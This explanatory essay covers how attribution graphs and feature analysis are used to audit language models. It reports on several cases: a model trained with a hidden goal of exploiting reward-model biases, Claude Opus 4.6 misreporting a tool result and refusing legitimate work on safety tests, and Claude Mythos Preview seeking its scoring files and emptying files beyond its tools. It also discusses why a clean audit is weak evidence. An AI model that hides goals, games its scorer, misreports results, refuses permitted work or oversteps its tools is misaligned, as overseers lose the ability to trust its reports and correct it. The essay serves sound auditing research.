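Traces could also help reveal whether a model has a goal that it doesn't disclose. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The training data included fictional reports that reward models give higher scores to responses with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for some of these quirks and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to show other quirks from the reports that it had never been trained to produce.

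Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 10 million features on this model and found a feature that represented the reward-model biases. It was active in all 100 short chats they tried. Without the chat format, it was active in only one of the same texts, a request for a poem, and one of the supposed biases concerned poems. The goal had apparently become part of how the model behaves as an assistant, whatever the subject.

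Interventions showed that this feature and several related ones influenced the output. After a one-line poem, the model tended to add a rhyme about writing the poem, a quirk it hadn't been trained to show. Turning down these bias features lowered the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, 42% of sampled continuations told the user to call 911 if they saw a crime, and 56% encouraged voting. Turning down the features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

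The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The bias features raised this answer's logit directly and through features for baking ingredients, but only weakly. Features for herbs and other ordinary parts of recipes raised it more. The researchers think training had given the model a general habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes, alongside the broader goal of satisfying reward models.

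The one-word answer therefore had two kinds of cause. An auditor who looked only for the goal would have overstated its role, but one who followed only the strongest pathways might have missed the goal and found just a strange association between herbs and chocolate.

Forcing the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weak pathway had some influence, but setting them to zero might not have changed it.

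This was an easier test than a real audit, because the researchers knew which goal to look for and their dictionary had been trained on the reports that described that goal.

### Graphs in system cards

By 2026 Anthropic was using attribution graphs to investigate models before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a case in which the model misreported the result from a tool, a program it can call while working. The tool had returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model said that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user.

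The graph, built with a related kind of dictionary, suggested a more innocent explanation. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result supported 492. But the model had already computed the right answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and an "ends in 91" feature from that computation supported 491. The model attended to both, and the earlier computation had the stronger effect.

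Anthropic shows deception features that became active after the model had written 491. Activity at a later token can't have caused an earlier one, so these features can't explain how the model produced the number.

However, they may reflect how the model represented its answer after giving it. The activation oracle, which translates activations into words, described the text after 491 as deceptive. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, the model wrote messages asking whether the output was really 491. Anthropic concludes that the model inserted the number without intending to deceive but then represented its own statement as misleading.

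The trace explains why the model gave that number better than it explains why the model said the tool had returned it. Anthropic also doesn't describe intervening on either feature, so it isn't clear whether weakening "ends in 91" would have made the model report 492.

In another case, Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, saying that this would undermine them. The request was meant to improve the tests, so Anthropic used feature activations and the activation oracle, without a graph, to check whether the model was inventing an excuse. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the user's message. Anthropic found no further features for concealment or false excuses when the model gave its reason. The model therefore seems to have misclassified the request.

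Anthropic's later cards seem to rely more on methods that are easier to apply at scale. The card for Claude Mythos Preview lists several ways of studying the model's internals, including sparse autoencoder features and estimates of how much individual features affect an output, but it does not list attribution graphs.

During that model's training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those where selected features were unusually active. In one of these transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored.

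Flagging transcripts this way shows where to look, but it can't replace tracing. The same card reports that features related to breaking rules made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where they led the model to be cautious or refuse. An active feature may therefore help cause an action or help suppress it. A graph's signed edges can help distinguish the two.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also has a section on the model's internals, in a chapter on the reliability of its alignment assessment.

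### What a clean audit is worth

Traces are useful for auditing because they can uncover causes that aren't visible in the output. The backward derivation looked like ordinary arithmetic, and the misreported result looked like possible deception. In both cases, tracing gave a specific explanation that researchers could test.

Finding no safety problem in a trace is much less informative than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important problems, so finding none should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

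Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and that an audit wrongly reports the goal in 5% of models that lack it.

| Chance of detecting a real goal | Chance of the goal after finding nothing | Chance of the goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 36% |
| 90% | 1% | 67% |

With the weaker audit, a negative result barely changes the estimate, while a positive result more than triples it. Nobody knows the detection rate of attribution graphs.

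Auditing more prompts may help less than expected, because the audit could miss the same mechanisms every time. For example, a goal that works mainly by directing attention might never appear in a graph with frozen attention.

The same caution applies within a single investigation. Anthropic based its explanation of the number 491 on a mechanism it found, but it concluded that Opus 4.6 wasn't inventing an excuse partly because it didn't find certain features. The dictionary might lack a feature for that kind of excuse.

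### "Hypothesis" and "decision"

Lindsey and colleagues often describe these mechanisms in mental terms, sometimes with quotation marks or a caveat. They call preeclampsia the model's primary hypothesis in the medical example and write that the model considers several possible rhymes.

The best argument for words like "hypothesis" is that they describe what the features do. The preeclampsia features link the patient's symptoms to the question the model outputs, much as a doctor's hypothesis would.

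Describing a model in mental terms can also lead to useful predictions. If a model works backwards from a suggested answer, changing the suggestion should change the derivation, and it did. Lindsey and colleagues similarly defend the word "planning" by pointing out that changing the strengths of the candidate rhymes changed the line the model wrote.

But people who consider a hypothesis usually also compare it with alternatives and recognise that it may be wrong. The traces don't show that the model does either. In the case of the man with swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two heart conditions.

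"Rejected" implies still more, that something counted against the alternative. In the pregnant patient's case, the features for gallbladder disease had less influence than those for preeclampsia, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report that anything suppressed them. It would be more accurate to say that preeclampsia outweighed gallbladder disease.

The "can't answer" features are more like a rejected option, because features for a familiar name suppress them. But the researchers say it is unclear whether this mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a guess based on which names are familiar.

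Some of the researchers' other terms go further than the evidence. They call the invented cosine "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth, and the backward derivation "motivated reasoning". The graph for the cosine contains no calculation, and the graph for the derivation shows that it depends on the user's answer. Neither shows an attitude to the truth or a motive, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't explain why the model used the user's answer.

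A feature's label may also overstate what the trace shows. When Mythos Preview emptied some files that it had no tool to delete, Anthropic found that a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Researchers usually choose such labels from the texts that activate a feature, so this feature could represent a kind of situation even if nothing in the model works like guilt.

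*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this question about the Mythos Preview card as a whole. The card uses emotion vectors (directions associated with particular emotions) and sparse autoencoder features. According to Peiris, it doesn't report the two together for the episodes that matter most for alignment. This leaves open whether the vectors track states that function like emotions or the situation the text describes.

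The word "decision" is reasonable if it means only that some features determined which output became most likely, and not that the model settled on an answer at a single moment. Pathways for complying with a request and for refusing it can compete within the same response.

The network also does not always determine which output a user sees. After the list of law schools, the model with the hidden goal had active features for reporting emergencies and for encouraging people to vote. From the same text, it mentioned 911 in 42% of samples and voting in 56%. The traced features explain why both continuations were likely, but random token sampling determined which one a user saw.
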